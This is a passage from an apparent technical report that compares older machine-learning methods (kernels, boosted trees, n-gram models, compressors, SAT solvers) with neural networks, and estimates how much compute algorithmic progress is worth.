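Far fewer examples contain enough information to identify the rule. Each one rules out about half of the wrong rules, so forty almost certainly leave only the right one. An older method, exhaustive search, can find it by testing all 75 million choices in seconds. Gaussian elimination, another older method that geometry provers also use, needs only slightly more than 100 examples because the rule is a simple equation about whether a sum is odd or even. Fixed kernels therefore have a weakness that some other methods without neural networks don't share.

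Networks can do much better than fixed kernels when the data give them partial clues. Suppose the inputs are +1 or −1 and the target is

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The first input alone predicts part of y. Once a network has learned to use that input, it can more easily detect the connection with x₂, and then the one with x₃. Theorists have proved that certain two-layer networks can learn such targets from a number of examples roughly proportional to d, while a fixed kernel needs about d³ examples to learn the last term. These proofs assume independent random inputs and particular training procedures.

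Under the odd-or-even rule, knowing any four of the five relevant bits doesn't help predict the label. Networks can still learn small cases. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026), ordinary training eventually solved a task of this kind in all ten runs. But if the label depends on 50 of the 100 bits, there are about 10²⁹ possible rules, and the slope that gradient descent follows is almost identical for all of them, so networks fail in practice. Gaussian elimination still needs only slightly more than 100 examples, provided their labels contain no errors.

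Feature learning helps little when the label changes smoothly with the inputs and doesn't depend on complicated combinations of them, because a fixed kernel can then learn it from a moderate number of examples. Real photographs fall somewhere between these extremes, and nobody knows exactly where.

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, found direct evidence that feature learning helps with photographs. They trained two networks to detect whether people were wearing glasses, training every layer of one but leaving the first layer of the other at its random starting values. Both fitted the training pictures equally well, but the fully trained network had a much lower error on new ones. Its first layer had learned to emphasise the pixels where glasses appear.

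Feature learning can also pick the wrong features. A network that detected lipstick with 91% accuracy relied mainly on the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered its accuracy by less than four points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.

### Kernels that learn features

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues then gave kernel machines a way to learn features, in a method they called recursive feature machines. It starts by training an ordinary kernel machine. Next, it measures how strongly the prediction f reacts to small changes in each input and records the results in a table:

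M = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

Here ∇f(xᵢ) lists how fast the prediction for example i changes with each input. The method then measures similarity again, using M to weight the differences between examples, trains a new kernel machine and repeats.

For example, suppose a prediction changes by 2 for each unit of the first input and by 0.1 for each unit of the second, regardless of the other input's value. The first input gets a weight of 2² = 4 and the second a weight of 0.1² = 0.01, so in the next round the first counts 400 times as much in the squared distance between two examples. M also records which combinations of inputs matter. The process needs no neural network, but the first round must detect the relevant inputs at least weakly for later rounds to strengthen them.

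Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest that trained networks do something similar in each layer. In networks trained to recognise four features in faces, such as smiles and neckties, the first layer's weights closely matched the table M, with correlations above 0.97. Across 121 smaller tasks, the typical correlation was above 0.85. M may not account for everything networks learn, especially in designs other than the fully connected ones the researchers studied.

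The mathematical guarantees so far cover a simplified, linear version of recursive feature machines. In *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (2024), Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy show that this version can fill in missing entries in tables that have a simple hidden structure. For instance, a table of 1,000 viewers' ratings of 1,000 films has a million entries but might depend on only 2,000 numbers, one for each viewer and one for each film. A method that learns this structure can work out the missing ratings.

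*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, 2026) proves that with n examples of dimension d, the error in the learned features shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so quadrupling the number of examples halves the error. The proof assumes well-behaved random inputs and a linear target. An ordinary linear method can also learn such a target from a number of examples proportional to d, so the result doesn't show that recursive feature machines escape the dᵏ problem.

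If these machines do escape it in practice, older methods can gain part of what fixed kernels lack. The idea came from studying neural networks, though, so more compute alone would not have been enough to find it in 2012. The machines also have not yet been shown to match convolutional networks on large collections of photographs.

### Trees and tables

Older methods have done much better on tables, such as medical records or lists of house sales, where each row is an example and each column a measurement. Shankar and colleagues found that the Gaussian kernel averaged 83.4% accuracy on 90 small tables. The neural tangent kernel, which copies the structure of a neural network, did no better, averaging 83.2%.

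The standard method for tables uses boosted decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the columns, such as whether a house has more than three bedrooms, and gives a prediction at the end of each path. Boosting adds many small trees one after another, each trained on the errors that remain:

new prediction = old prediction + η · (next tree's estimate of the error)

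where η is a small number such as 0.1. If the current prediction for a house is £200,000 and it sold for £260,000, the remaining error is £60,000. The next tree might estimate an error of £50,000 for houses like it, which raises the prediction by £5,000. Later trees correct what is left.

Trees choose the columns that help most and ignore the rest, so they do a limited kind of feature learning. They have trouble with the odd-or-even rule because asking about any one bit doesn't improve the prediction. In most real tables, however, people have already chosen columns that mean something on their own. For example, the size of a house is very useful for predicting its price, while a single pixel is almost useless for deciding whether a picture shows a cat.

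Boosted trees gain little from extra compute on a fixed table, because after a certain number of trees the method starts fitting noise in the data. For years, though, the compute they could use was enough to keep them ahead of neural networks on tabular data.

The most serious neural challenger is TabPFN, a transformer trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. Given the labelled rows of a new table, it predicts the missing labels without further training. In 2025 its developers reported that, on tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN running for a few seconds beat a combination of the strongest older methods tuned for four hours. Boosted trees can't use compute for this kind of advance training because they start from scratch on each new table.

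Researchers have since answered that challenge with an older method. *xRFM* (Belkin, 2025) describes a program that uses a tree to divide a table into groups of similar rows and then applies a recursive feature machine to each group. In a comparison with 31 other methods, including boosted trees and the second version of TabPFN, it had the best overall results on 100 tables where the task was to predict a number. On 200 tables where the task was to choose a category, it beat boosted trees and was competitive with the best methods. xRFM's developers ran this comparison themselves, and newer versions of TabPFN have appeared since.

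Kernels have also done well on some scientific data. Adlam and colleagues used them to predict how mutations affect a virus protein that researchers want to use in gene therapy. The kernels beat the best published results on three of the six tests and came close on the other three. On a set of about 400,000 molecules, their kernel scored 0.265, above two basic neural networks (0.202 and 0.227) but below the best one (0.301). These kernels also copied the structure of neural networks, but they needed no network training, and the datasets were small enough to keep the computation manageable.

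## Could word counting and compression have learned language as well?

A program can learn to predict the next word from ordinary text without anyone labeling it, because the text itself shows which word comes next. The program can therefore learn from trillions of examples, far more than people could label for an image classifier. This gives older methods a better chance with language than with photographs. N-gram models, which count words, and the stronger file compressors, which mostly count characters, are better candidates than scripted chatbots for Kosoy's comparison with GPT-3.

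### Counting, smoothing and backing off

An n-gram model looks at the last n − 1 words and estimates the chance that the next word is w:

P(w | last n − 1 words) = count(last n − 1 words, then w) / count(last n − 1 words)

If "the vet weighed" appears 500 times in the training text and "the" comes next in 300 of those places, a four-gram model gives "the" a probability of 60%.

Word counting has trouble with sequences that the training text doesn't contain. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000⁵ five-word sequences, or about 3 × 10²³, and two trillion words of text can include at most one in 150 billion of them. Most of the rest are nonsense, but the number of sensible sequences also grows quickly with length. If only four words were plausible at each point, there would still be about 10²⁴ passages of forty words. The formula gives every unseen sequence a probability of zero, so if one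 appears later, the log loss is infinite.

Smoothing moves some probability from sequences in the training text to sequences that don't appear there. Kneser-Ney smoothing, long the standard method, subtracts a small amount from each count and redistributes the total according to shorter contexts. For those contexts, it counts how many different words a word follows, not how often it appears. "Francisco" is a common word, but it nearly always follows "San", so it is a poor guess after anything else.

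Backing off is cruder. If the program can't find the whole sequence, it drops the earliest word and tries again. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) introduced a version called Stupid Backoff, which multiplies the score by 0.4 for every dropped word. Suppose "vet weighed the hamster" never appears, but "weighed the" appears 2,000 times and "hamster" follows it three times. The score for "hamster" is 0.4 × 3/2,000, or 0.0006. These scores don't add up to 1, so they aren't true probabilities, but they take very little computation. Brants and colleagues found that the quality of Stupid Backoff approached that of Kneser-Ney smoothing as the amount of text grew.

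A blog post from the same period, *using google as language model* (2006), measured how much a model improves with longer contexts when it mixes the estimates from all lengths. With word frequencies alone, the log loss was 13.7 bits per word. It fell to 9.3 with one previous word, 9.0 with two and 8.6 with three, but only to 8.5 with four or five. When the model used up to five previous words, the best mixture gave half its weight to the estimate from one previous word and 2% to the estimate from five. The test used a single file of 1,557 words, so the exact figures mean little, but the loss levels off as one would expect if most long sequences never recur.

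### Trillion-word models at Google

Google counted so many words for its translation programs. Translation programs of the time combined two models, one that estimated which English sentences could be translations of a foreign sentence and one that estimated how likely each sentence was as English. The first needed translated documents, which were scarce, but the second could use any English text. *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* (Franz and Brants, 2006) describes how Google went from the usual few billion words to a collection a thousand times larger. The 2007 system used up to two trillion tokens and stored up to 300 billion n-grams.

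*First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) recalls the shock when Google's Franz Och presented such results at a workshop in 2005. Each doubling of the amount of text raised translation quality by about the same number of points. Quality was measured by BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences it shares with human translations. Going from a billion words to a trillion takes about ten doublings, and another ten would require a thousand trillion words.

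The translation researcher Miles Osborne got much less out of web text. In *Deviations in language models on the web* (2010), he wrote that after building a five-gram model from 144 billion tokens he found it "next-to-impossible to get anything useful out of it". He suspected that word frequencies on the web differed from those in edited writing. This was one person's experience, and a later model with 975 billion tokens did improve translations, but only by 0.5 to 1.4 BLEU points, a small gain for so much text.

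Compute soon stopped being the obstacle. In 2013 an academic group with modest hardware won the main contest for translation into English. Saphra and colleagues credit the win to KenLM, an efficient program for building n-gram models. Neural translation then ended what they call a decade of "seemingly unbeatable growth".

*On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (Khayrallah and Koehn, 2018) has a chart showing a neural translation system overtaking an older one as training data grew. The systems were trained on eleven collections of translated text, each about twice as large as the last, from under a million words to several hundred million. With the smallest collection, the older system, which used a big n-gram model, scored 21.8 and the neural system scored 1.6. With the largest, the older system scored 30.4 and the neural one 31.1. The last doubling added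 0.3 points to the older system's score and 0.8 to the neural one's. A researcher with little data would have been right to choose the older method, and would have had no reason to expect the neural one to overtake it with more data.

Saphra and colleagues point out that neural language models also improve roughly with the logarithm of their training data. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't explain why word counting lost.

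### Contexts of any length

Five-gram models ignore everything before the last four words. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed this limit. Its ∞-gram model finds the longest stretch at the end of the prompt that also occurs in its training text, and predicts what followed it there.

A table of counts for every possible length would be far too big. The five-gram table alone would fill 28 terabytes for 1.4 trillion tokens. Liu and colleagues instead used a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to one another. The program finds the first and last occurrences by repeatedly halving the search range, and the distance between them gives the count. About 40 halvings are enough for a list of 1.4 trillion entries. The index takes 10 terabytes of disk, and a count takes less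 than 20 milliseconds, however long the phrase is.

Building that index took about two days on a machine with 128 processor cores. Assuming 10 billion operations per core per second, this is about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than half of AlexNet's training compute and under a millionth of GPT-3's. Yet the index covers more text than GPT-3 was trained on. Liu and colleagues built indexes for 5 trillion tokens in total. Plain word counting stops benefiting from more compute once a program has counted everything in a collection of text, which takes very little compute by modern standards.

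For their accuracy test, Liu and colleagues used an index of 360 billion tokens, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test material. The ∞-gram gave the correct next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a five-gram model. The typical match was only six tokens long, but when the program could match 15 or more, it was right over 75% of the time. It was good at finishing long words, common phrases and names, such as "Trinity College" after "Tr", but poor at recalling facts, such as which name should come next.

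For more than half of all tokens, the matching passages in the training text all continued with the same token, so the ∞-gram gave that token a probability of one. It was right in 75% of these cases. In the other 25%, it gave the true token a probability of zero, which makes its log loss infinite. Liu and colleagues didn't calculate a log loss for the ∞-gram alone, but mixed its estimates with those of neural language models. The table converts their results into bits per token. The GPT-2 and Llama 2 rows aren't comparable with each other, because the two families divide text into tokens differently and the ∞-gram had more text to search in the Llama 2 tests.

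| Neural model | Adjustable numbers | Log loss alone | Log loss with the ∞-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 117 million | 4.51 | 3.76 |
| GPT-2, largest | 1.6 billion | 3.87 | 3.31 |
| Llama 2, medium | 13 billion | 2.44 | 2.14 |
| Llama 2, largest | 70 billion | 2.22 | 1.98 |

In both families, a smaller network with the ∞-gram had a lower log loss than the largest network without it. By this measure, a lookup table replaced a lot of neural network training. But in preliminary experiments, adding the ∞-gram didn't seem to help the models write text and sometimes made the results worse, because it occasionally inserted a completely irrelevant token and the text then went off topic. A few such mistakes can have little effect on log loss, which is averaged over all tokens, but a model generating text has to continue from each one.

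The mixtures worked because the two methods made different errors. Even where Llama 2 gave the true token a very low probability, the ∞-gram was right more than 20% of the time.

Liu and colleagues also tested how well the ∞-gram predicts text written by neural models. Overall it did about as well as on human text. It predicted text from larger models somewhat better, which suggests that larger models copy more from their training data. Simple counting therefore predicts many of the word choices that transformers and human writers make. This overlap can't show that a transformer only counts, since an n-gram model can agree on every common phrase and still fail where the meaning matters.

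### What similar words contribute

An n-gram model treats words as unrelated symbols. Suppose its training text often mentions vets weighing hamsters but never gerbils. Given "the vet weighed the gerbil and", the model finds no match for the full context and falls back on the words that usually follow "and", even though the sentences about hamsters show what is likely to come next.

Neural language models avoid this by representing each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, as *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) explains. Training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. The network calculates its prediction from these vectors, and a small change in them usually changes the prediction only slightly. What it learns about hamsters therefore applies to gerbils as well, and a single sentence provides evidence about an enormous number of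 sentences that nobody has written.

Older methods can get some of this benefit. In the early 1990s, researchers at IBM grouped words into classes by the words that tend to appear near them, then counted sequences of classes instead of words. With 1,000 classes there are 10¹⁵ possible five-class sequences, 300 million times fewer than five-word sequences. But there are 10³⁰ ten-class sequences, so the data shortage returns with longer contexts. Each word also stays in one class, even though "bank" is similar to "shore" in some sentences and to "lender" in others. A transformer recalculates each word's vector from the words around it and can treat two long passages as similar even if they share few words.

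Adding text would lengthen the ∞-gram's matches very slowly. The largest Llama 2 model's uncertainty about each token is equivalent to a choice among four or five equally likely options. Lengthening the ∞-gram's typical match by one token should therefore take four or five times as much text. A million times as much text, about 4 × 10¹⁷ tokens or roughly what everyone on Earth says in six years, would add only nine or ten tokens to the typical match. Accuracy would probably still be below the 75% that the ∞-gram now reaches on matches of that length, because many of today's long matches come from copied passages, such as licences and quotations.

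Extra compute can create practice games but not this text, because a word counter that learned from its own output would only recover the statistics it started with. Output from a neural language model would be more useful, but then the network would have done the learning. For n-gram models, the answer to Kosoy's question is therefore almost certainly no, with any amount of compute. The limitation is in counting rather than in the text, since Solomonoff induction could in theory learn far more from the same words.

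### Compressing Wikipedia

File compression allows a more exact comparison, because a compressor has to assign a proper probability to everything it reads. *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney, ranks more than 200 programs by how small they can make the first billion bytes of a 2006 English Wikipedia file. The total includes the size of the decompression program, so nobody can win by hiding the text inside it. Improvements that run within certain hardware limits can qualify for the Hutter Prize, an award for compressing human knowledge.

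The table shows some of the results as of March 2026. Different people tested the programs on different computers, so the times are only a rough guide.

| Program | Method | Total size (million bytes) | Bits per byte | Time to compress | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nncp | Transformer | 107.3 | 0.86 | 2.8 days | 7.6 GB |
| cmix | Many models mixed by networks | 108.2 | 0.87 | 7.2 days | 31 GB |
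| durilca'kingsize | PPM | 127.8 | 1.02 | 23 minutes | 13 GB |
| paq8hp12any | PAQ | 132.4 | 1.06 | 10.5 hours | 1.9 GB |
| ppmd | PPM | 184.0 | 1.47 | 15 minutes | 0.26 GB |
| CTW | Context tree weighting | 212.0 | 1.70 | 5.3 hours | 0.14 GB |
| gzip | Repeated strings | 322.6 | 2.58 | 2 minutes | 0.002 GB |

PPM (prediction by partial matching) is an n-gram model for characters. It finds the longest recent context that has appeared before and predicts the next character from counts of what followed it. If the next character is new in that context, PPM records an "escape" and moves to a shorter context. It starts with empty counts and updates them as it reads.

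PAQ runs many counting models at once, each with a different kind of context, and Mahoney explains that it combines their predictions of the next bit with a neural network. If model i gives a probability pᵢ that the bit is a 1, the simplest version of this network calculates

p = σ( Σ wᵢ · ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose two models each give a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. With weights of 1, the formula multiplies the two odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%, which makes sense if the models rely on independent evidence. With weights of ½, the result stays at 80%, which is right if they rely on the same evidence. After every bit, gradient descent adjusts the weights to favour the models that predicted it well. This network is tiny and starts from scratch on each file, so PAQ still gets most of its knowledge of the text from counting. The program cmix uses the same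 idea but adds an LSTM, a larger kind of neural network, so its score is weaker evidence for older methods.

Among the programs in the table that don't use a neural network, durilca has the best result. Its output is 19% larger than nncp's, but it took less than a hundredth of the time, even though nncp ran on a graphics chip. Using a neural network doesn't guarantee a good score. For example, lstm-compress, which uses a small LSTM, takes over a day and produces 174.0 million bytes, far more than durilca.

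The 19% gap, or 0.16 bits per byte, adds up over a long text. On average, nncp would assign a passage of 1,000 characters a probability about 10⁴⁹ times as high as durilca would. But nncp is still not a chatbot. A billion bytes is very little text for a neural network, and at this scale counting is nearly as good. As in translation, the neural method's lead grows when there is much more to learn from. Durilca can already hold the counts for the whole benchmark file in memory, so a bigger computer would help it little.

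### Does the size of the model count?

Modern language models do most of their learning before they are given the file. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, on the same billion bytes. It reduced them to 8.3% of their original size, compared with 10.7% for nncp. But at two bytes per number, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes. If the model counts as part of the decompression program, the total is about 140 times the size of the original file.

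Counting the model's size is fair when the goal is to compress one file, especially since Chinchilla had probably been trained on much of Wikipedia. It is less fair when people use the model on many texts. At these two rates, Chinchilla's extra savings would make up for its size after nearly six terabytes of similar text. The programs in Mahoney's ranking avoid the problem by learning from the file as they compress it, so nncp's total includes everything it had to learn about the file.

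Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, argued that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test, in which a computer has to pass for a human in written conversation. He cited an estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that written English contains about one bit per character. The leading programs have since compressed the benchmark's Wikipedia file to less than one bit per byte, and none of them can hold a conversation. This doesn't refute Mahoney, because the file is full of repetitive formatting codes that are easier to compress than prose, but it does show that a program can score well on this file without understanding language.

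Among neural language models, better compression goes with better results on other tasks, as *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) notes in its history of the idea. One of the studies behind this claim, *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), used already trained models to compress outside texts. These models all learned in similar ways, so the pattern may not hold for a word counter. The ∞-gram experiments suggest it doesn't, since log loss improved considerably without any improvement in writing.

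### Recent language models without neural networks

A few researchers are still looking for alternatives to neural language models. *Data-Driven Variational Basis Learning Beyond Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a "Basis-State Language Model", which would describe the preceding text as a combination of basic patterns learned from data. It would update the strength of each pattern with every new word and use the updated strengths to predict the next one. This could provide the measure of similarity between contexts that n-gram models lack, because passages with similar pattern strengths would lead to similar predictions. So far the model is mainly a mathematical design, and the paper does not claim that it matches transformers in practice.

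*MeMo* (2025) describes a model that stores text directly in tables of numbers called correlation matrix memories. To record that value v goes with key k, the program adds the product of their vectors to a table M:

M = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

If all keys have length 1, multiplying M by one of them returns the matching value plus some interference from the other values. With random keys of d numbers each, the interference is small as long as n is well below d. The program can write a new fact into the table without gradient descent, and people can find and edit what it has stored. MeMo stacks such tables in layers, much as a neural network does. Its developers describe it as a way to bring explicit knowledge back into neural language models, so it is not purely an alternative to them.

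*MeMo* showed experimentally that this design can memorise sequences of tokens. The ∞-gram can already look up any sequence in trillions of tokens exactly, but it still predicts poorly when given new text.

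## How much compute is a better method worth?

The results of the comparisons so far vary widely. At an optimistic rate of improvement, the Go program Crazy Stone would have needed about 800 times more compute to match the first AlphaGo, while no amount of compute would let a word counter match GPT-3. Researchers who compare training methods measure such differences as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old method needs 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for a result that a new one reaches with 10¹⁸, the gain is 5.

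There is no general reason why a better method should be worth the same multiple of compute at every budget.

### Why the gain changes with the budget

Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect predictor would have some log loss. Researchers call the part above that minimum the reducible loss. In neural language models, it falls roughly as a power of the training compute C. Suppose it is A·C^(−a) for an old method and B·C^(−b) for a new one, where experiments determine the four constants. The old method matches the new one when its own budget, C_old, satisfies

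A·C_old^(−a) = B·C^(−b)

which gives

C_old = (A/B)^(1/a) · C^(b/a)

Dividing by C shows that the gain is proportional to C^(b/a − 1). The gain is constant if the two exponents are equal, and grows without limit as C increases if b is larger than a. For example, if b is twice a, the old method's budget must increase a hundredfold to match each tenfold increase in the new method's budget, so the gain grows tenfold.

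If the old method's loss levels off above the target, the equation has no solution, and no budget is enough.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain from a better method as a function f(C) of the compute budget C. The old method with budget C performs as well as the new one with budget C/f(C). Many economic models of AI still use a single number for the gain at every budget. *GATE* (2025), which describes Epoch AI's model of automation, lists this simplification among the model's limitations.

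*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the problem with an extreme case, in which capability equals

min(A, T) · T

where A now stands for the quality of the algorithms and T for training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, and raising only T to 1,000 multiplies capability by 100. Raising both multiplies it by 10,000. In such a world, it makes little sense to ask what share of the progress came from better methods.

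### LSTMs and transformers

When Xu proposed his useful compute range in 2021, he cited only one published comparison, between transformers and LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues have since compared the same two designs on ordinary web text. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million adjustable numbers and LSTMs with 1.6 to about 20 million, and tuned the training settings for each design. The largest run took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per adjustable number per token. That is less than half of AlexNet's training compute and about a millionth of GPT-3's.

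They then fitted a curve to the best results of each design:

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7·C^(−0.067)

Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2·C^(−0.093)

The loss here uses natural logarithms, so one unit equals 1.44 bits per token. The minimum loss of 1.9 is an estimate. The transformer's gain was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3, which both designs reach easily, and 29 at the harder threshold of 4.4. The figure of 29 probably depends on extending the fitted curve a little, because the curve implies that an LSTM needs around 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach 4.4, several times more than the largest LSTM run seems to have used. Extending the curve further, to the training budgets of 2017, gives a gain of about 77.

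These gains are measured from the LSTM's budget, whereas Kosoy's questions start from the modern system's budget. That gives larger numbers because the older method has to go further along its flatter curve. With the fitted constants, the formula for C_old implies that an LSTM would need about 12,000 times GPT-3's compute to match a transformer trained with GPT-3's budget. This is 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about a tenth of what a leading AI company buys in a year. To match a transformer trained with Grok 4's budget, an LSTM would need about 200,000 times Grok 4's compute, which the company would take 2,700 years to buy at the same rate. This calculation starts from tiny models and extends the transformer's curve by six to nine orders of magnitude and the LSTM's by about ten to fifteen, so it mainly shows how quickly a small difference in exponents adds up.

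The measured gap also depends on how well the researchers tuned the older design. In the 2010s, researchers usually trained LSTMs with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network to stop it from memorising a small dataset. Turning dropout off lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted curve, that improvement is worth about eight times more compute, as much as the gain from LSTM to transformer at the easier threshold. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or change the exponents. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have not made a similar effort for LSTMs.

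### How gains add up

Gundlach and colleagues also tested smaller improvements to the transformer by removing them one at a time. Most had gains below 2. A newer activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input, had a gain of 1.17, and a newer way of representing each word's position had a gain of 1.44. Multiplying the separate gains for four such changes predicts a total of about 3.5, but reversing all four together showed a gain of only 1.33. Their explanation is that parts from the same period work better together. An old part may perform worse in a modern transformer than it did in its original design, which makes the modern part look like a bigger improvement than it was.

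These small changes made about the same difference at every scale Gundlach and colleagues tested. Besides the transformer, they found one other change whose gain depended strongly on scale, a new rule for dividing compute between network size and training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger networks. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the network. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the two rules give similar results at moderate budgets, but that the gain from DeepMind's rule approaches a factor of 10 at larger ones.

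*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* combines its own measurements with published estimates to calculate a total gain of 3,360-fold for language models by 2023. The version on the website of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, still gives the earlier figure of 6,930-fold and attributes close to 90% of it to changes whose gain depends on scale. That percentage is calculated from logarithms, so a tenfold gain counts as half of a hundredfold gain.

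Such totals are very sensitive to the exponents. Changing the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25%, while keeping both curves matched to the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, could lower the total from 3,360 to 485 or raise it to 35,860.

### Where the figure of 22,000 comes from

The most widely quoted estimate is larger. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed published results for 231 language models on two standard types of text, Wikipedia articles and a collection of mostly newspaper articles. They assumed that better methods act like a steadily growing multiplier on network size and the amount of data. They estimated that the compute needed for a given log loss halved about every eight months, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about five to fourteen months. At this rate, the total gain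 from 2014 to 2023 would be about 22,000-fold. Over the same period, training compute grew about a millionfold.

Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation. No pair of models in their data showed even a 10,000-fold gain. They also warn that some recent innovations may do little for small models, and that older designs can be more efficient than transformers at small scales. They estimated the transformer's gain at 7.2-fold, with a range from 3.3 to 46.

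Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that laboratories don't choose their budgets at random. If laboratories with better methods tend to use less data because they need less, their models will do well with small datasets, and a statistical analysis will underestimate how much data helps. It will then attribute too much of the improvement over time to progress in methods.

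The rate of progress in using data is β_year/β, where β_year measures how fast the loss falls with time and β measures how fast it falls with more data. In experiments that hold the method fixed, β is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimate about 0.04. If their estimate is nine times too low, the rate of progress is nine times too high. The total gain grows exponentially with this rate, so applying the same correction to all progress in methods would reduce the gain since 2014 from a factor of 22,000 to about 3.

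Whitfill presents this only as a first-pass estimate, since the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the sizes of the models in their data. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if laboratories with better methods use more data. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the bias.

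Gundlach and colleagues' total is closer to 22,000 than to 3, but they explain it differently. If a gain grows with the compute budget and budgets grow every year, the gain grows every year even when nobody invents anything. They imagine a series of transformers with the same design, each trained with more compute than the last. The design appears to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

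Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, shows how much the gain depends on compute in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. An earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper put the total gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the same changes have a total gain of only 155. Forethought adds that even 155 may overstate the gain from methods that work at any scale. Gundlach and colleagues assign a constant gain of 2 to mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network works on each token, but later studies found gains of 7 to 20 that keep growing with compute.

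In image classification, the rate of progress depends on the target accuracy. According to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy on ImageNet halved about every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halved in less than one month. The higher target was close to the best accuracy of the time, and older methods could barely reach it, if at all.

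None of these estimates is precise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried to measure progress directly by finding newer models that matched older ones with less compute. The results varied widely, and there were too few models to test whether the gains depended on scale. Epoch AI notes that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change the estimates nearly tenfold, and that most of the progress might come from better training data. Gundlach and colleagues also tested only neural networks trained by gradient descent, so even perfect measurements would not show how much more compute older methods, as this report defines them, would need to match modern ones.

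### Old solvers on new machines

Researchers have directly compared old and new programs that don't use neural networks. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old SAT solvers on a new computer and new solvers on an old one. A SAT solver takes a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "x is true or y is false", and must find values that satisfy every condition or prove that no such values exist.

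The standard method of the early 1990s guesses the value of one variable, works out what follows and goes back when it reaches a contradiction. Later solvers also learn from each contradiction. If a solver finds that x, y and z can't all be true, it adds that as a new condition, so it never tries that combination elsewhere in the search.

Fichte and colleagues chose 200 problems of mixed difficulty and allowed 900 seconds for each. The old computer had a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one, bought in 2019, had 3 GHz processors. The table shows how many problems each solver finished.

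| Solver | Year | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers solved an average of 94 problems on the old computer, compared with 80 for the old solvers on the new computer. Each group solved 124 problems if we count every problem that at least one of its three solvers finished. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have mattered at least as much as better hardware.

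However, the hardware and software improvements reinforced each other. The old solvers on the old computer solved an average of 53 problems. Changing only the computer added 27, changing only the solvers added 41, and changing both added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. The new solvers made much better use of the faster computer than the old ones did, just as transformers make better use of extra compute than LSTMs do.

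Some of the oldest programs hardly benefited from the new computer. Satz, from 1998, solved seven problems on the old computer and nine on the new one. A plain version of the guess-and-go-back method, written by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, solved six on the old computer and four on the new one. It did benefit from the new computer when a separate program simplified each problem first. It then solved four on the old computer and 45 on the new one.

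The experiment has limits. Each solver ran as a single process, although modern computers can run many at once, and some recent solvers may be tuned so closely to modern machines that they do badly on old ones. Nobody gave the old solvers more time until they matched the new ones, so the results compare twenty years of hardware with twenty years of software but don't give a compute-equivalent gain.

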